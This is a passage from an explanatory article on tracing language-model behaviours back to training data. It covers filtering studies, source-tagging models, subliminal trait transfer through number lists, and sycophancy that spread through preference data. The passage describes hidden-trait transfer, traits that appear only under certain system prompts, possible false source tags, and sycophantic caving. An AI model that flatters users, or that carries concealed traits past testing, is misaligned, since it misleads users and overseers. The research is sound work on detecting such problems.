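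Filtering worked much less well in Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They briefly fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven resulting behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various attribution methods ranked as most responsible, then retrained the model. Except for refusals, this mostly worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. The model also kept using bold after they removed all bold type from the training data.

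The methods weren't simply broken. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model broadly misbehave, with 6,000 harmless ones. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it considered most harmful:

| Method | Share of the harmful examples removed | Misbehavior after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
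| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviors were already present before the fine-tuning and that almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviors. If Rosser and Lee are right, the attribution methods were applied to the wrong stage of training. They used a small sample of the data and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so full training might give different results.

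The length of the training run also matters. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC, a method that follows an example's effect through each training step instead of using a formula for the finished model. They trained small models to do arithmetic and scored MAGIC by how well it predicted the effect of removing data, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Over a window of 100 steps, the larger model's scores were between 0.86 and 0.99. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the computed effects became too large for the usual number formats, which stop at about 10³⁸. The effects grew by at least 0.4% per step, which multiplies them by more than 10⁵² over the whole run. Capping the growth prevented the overflow, but the scores were then only 0.17 and 0.22, which could easily be chance.

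Even accurate rankings of individual examples applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new rankings had almost nothing in common with the old ones. The patterns for whole types of data did carry over. In another test, the model solved none of 200 problems when all the worked examples were removed from its training data, but solved 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who wants to use such methods has to save intermediate versions of the model and the order of the data, and should expect more reliable answers about datasets than about single examples.

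All of these tests start from a known behavior, and OpenAI had no reason to test for goblins in advance. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes an attempt to predict side effects from the preference data itself. According to Ai2, one cluster it found was about fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, and training had made OLMo more willing to write such stories.

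### A model that reports its sources

A developer who plans ahead can train a model to label its answers with their source. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset a tag and uses every training example in two forms, once as an ordinary question and answer, and once with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Users of the finished model get normal answers, while a developer who adds the marker also gets a tag.

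Mo and colleagues trained two models, each with eight billion weights, on five datasets covering fictional authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. On new questions from these datasets, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average. Their accuracy was lowest on the misconceptions, at 85% and 90%. A separate classifier that had only one billion weights and read the finished answers averaged 98% and 99%, so building the tags into the model did not make them more accurate in this test.

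DebugLM did better on a multiple-choice test, where each answer was a single letter. The text-matching methods had almost no text to match, but DebugLM could still use the question, which may be enough to recognize the dataset. It also distinguished 199 fictional authors, each with a separate tag. When an answer drew on two sources, it produced both correct tags in over 99% of cases, although the test allowed ten tries and didn't penalize wrong tags.

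The main weakness is that Mo and colleagues count a tag as correct if the question came from the dataset it names. They didn't retrain the models without a dataset to see whether the tagged behavior disappeared. The five topics are also easy to tell apart, so a model could do well by sorting questions by subject. Suppose a model with such tags had learned from the Nerdy reward to mention goblins, and mentioned one in an answer about medicine. It might well give the tag for the medical data, and investigators would then look in the wrong place. In a provenance graph, these tags should count as declared links, like an AI agent's own citations.

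DebugLM can't be added to a finished model, and nobody has tested it with millions of overlapping sources. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags. Developers can also use the tags to block a suspect source while investigating it. If a developer puts the marker and a dataset's tag before a question, the model refuses nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost no others.

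### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discards outputs that contain anything other than numbers. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than it did before training.

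The leading explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher's preference for cats shifts its internal calculations, which slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers it writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, which also changes its answers about animals. Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it remained far behind the teacher.

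Reading the number lists won't reveal a preference for cats, and data attribution helps only sometimes. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked such data with EK-FAC and retrained students on parts of it. For a love of dogs in one Qwen model, the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. For elephants, the ranking was much less informative, and on an OLMo model, rankings of whole number lists were nearly useless except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent reason for these differences.

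A lineage record could settle the matter quickly. If it includes the teacher's system prompt, an investigator can read that the teacher was told to love cats. If it has only the teacher's name and version, the investigator can still ask that model its favorite animal, but this wouldn't reveal a trait that came from a missing prompt. The record also shows whether teacher and student share a base model, which strongly affects the risk that a trait passes to the student.

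The effect is fragile, but researchers disagree about what it takes to prevent it:

- **A different base model** usually weakens the effect or eliminates it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. Among one family's students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but 0.8 points when they differed in starting weights and the order of their training data.
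- **Training all the weights** eliminated the effect for Nief and colleagues, who otherwise trained an adapter. With an adapter, it was strongest at a medium size and faded when the adapter was too small or too large. Tang and colleagues still observed the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights.
- **Shuffling the numbers** destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). But when Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.
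- **A different system prompt** after training can hide the effect. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

The last condition matters especially for regressions. If the refund shop tests a new model without a system prompt and then adds one in the product, a trait could appear that did not show up in any of its tests.

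### Recording which model wrote the data

Something similar to the animal-preference experiments happened in a real training pipeline. Sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update, increased in OLMo 3 7B during preference training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%.

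The training data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 conversations, and the model never wrongly gave in. The preferred responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's probe method ranked highest didn't help, although the same method had worked on OLMo 2's harmful answers.

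The explanation was that, in about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one. Preference training makes a model more like the one that wrote the preferred responses and less like the one that wrote the rejected ones, apparently even in ways that can't be seen in any single pair.

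To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models on responses from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred responses to that of the other writer accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. With the original two writers, the student gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the writers' roles, making the tiny model's responses the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%, well below the 12% before preference training.

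The swap shows that the choice of writers caused the change, but it doesn't prove that their sycophancy did. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, but they also differ from small ones in many other ways. All the students had seven or eight billion weights, so larger students might respond differently.

Blank and colleagues could make these predictions because OLMo 3's developers had documented which models wrote the data. The researchers could not do the same for the original preference data of another model, Tülu 3, because its documentation doesn't specify which model wrote each response. Dataset versioning tools can preserve the text of these responses, but they record which model wrote them only if someone adds that information. A useful record would include the model's exact version and base model, its system prompt and sampling settings, and any filters the developers applied afterwards.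 For preference data, it should identify the model that wrote each response in a pair.

This information also makes retraining tests practical. A developer can't retrain a model 378,000 times to leave out each pair in turn, but if 20 writers produced the pairs, leaving out each writer's data in turn takes only 20 retrainings.

If the record is missing, researchers can sometimes infer the teacher from the student's style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares grammatical patterns in a model's answers with those of candidate teachers. The method used answers to math problems to correctly link all twelve tested descendants of DeepSeek-R1 to that model, even though they had received further training. But such a match can't recover the teacher's system prompt, which is where the love of cats came from.
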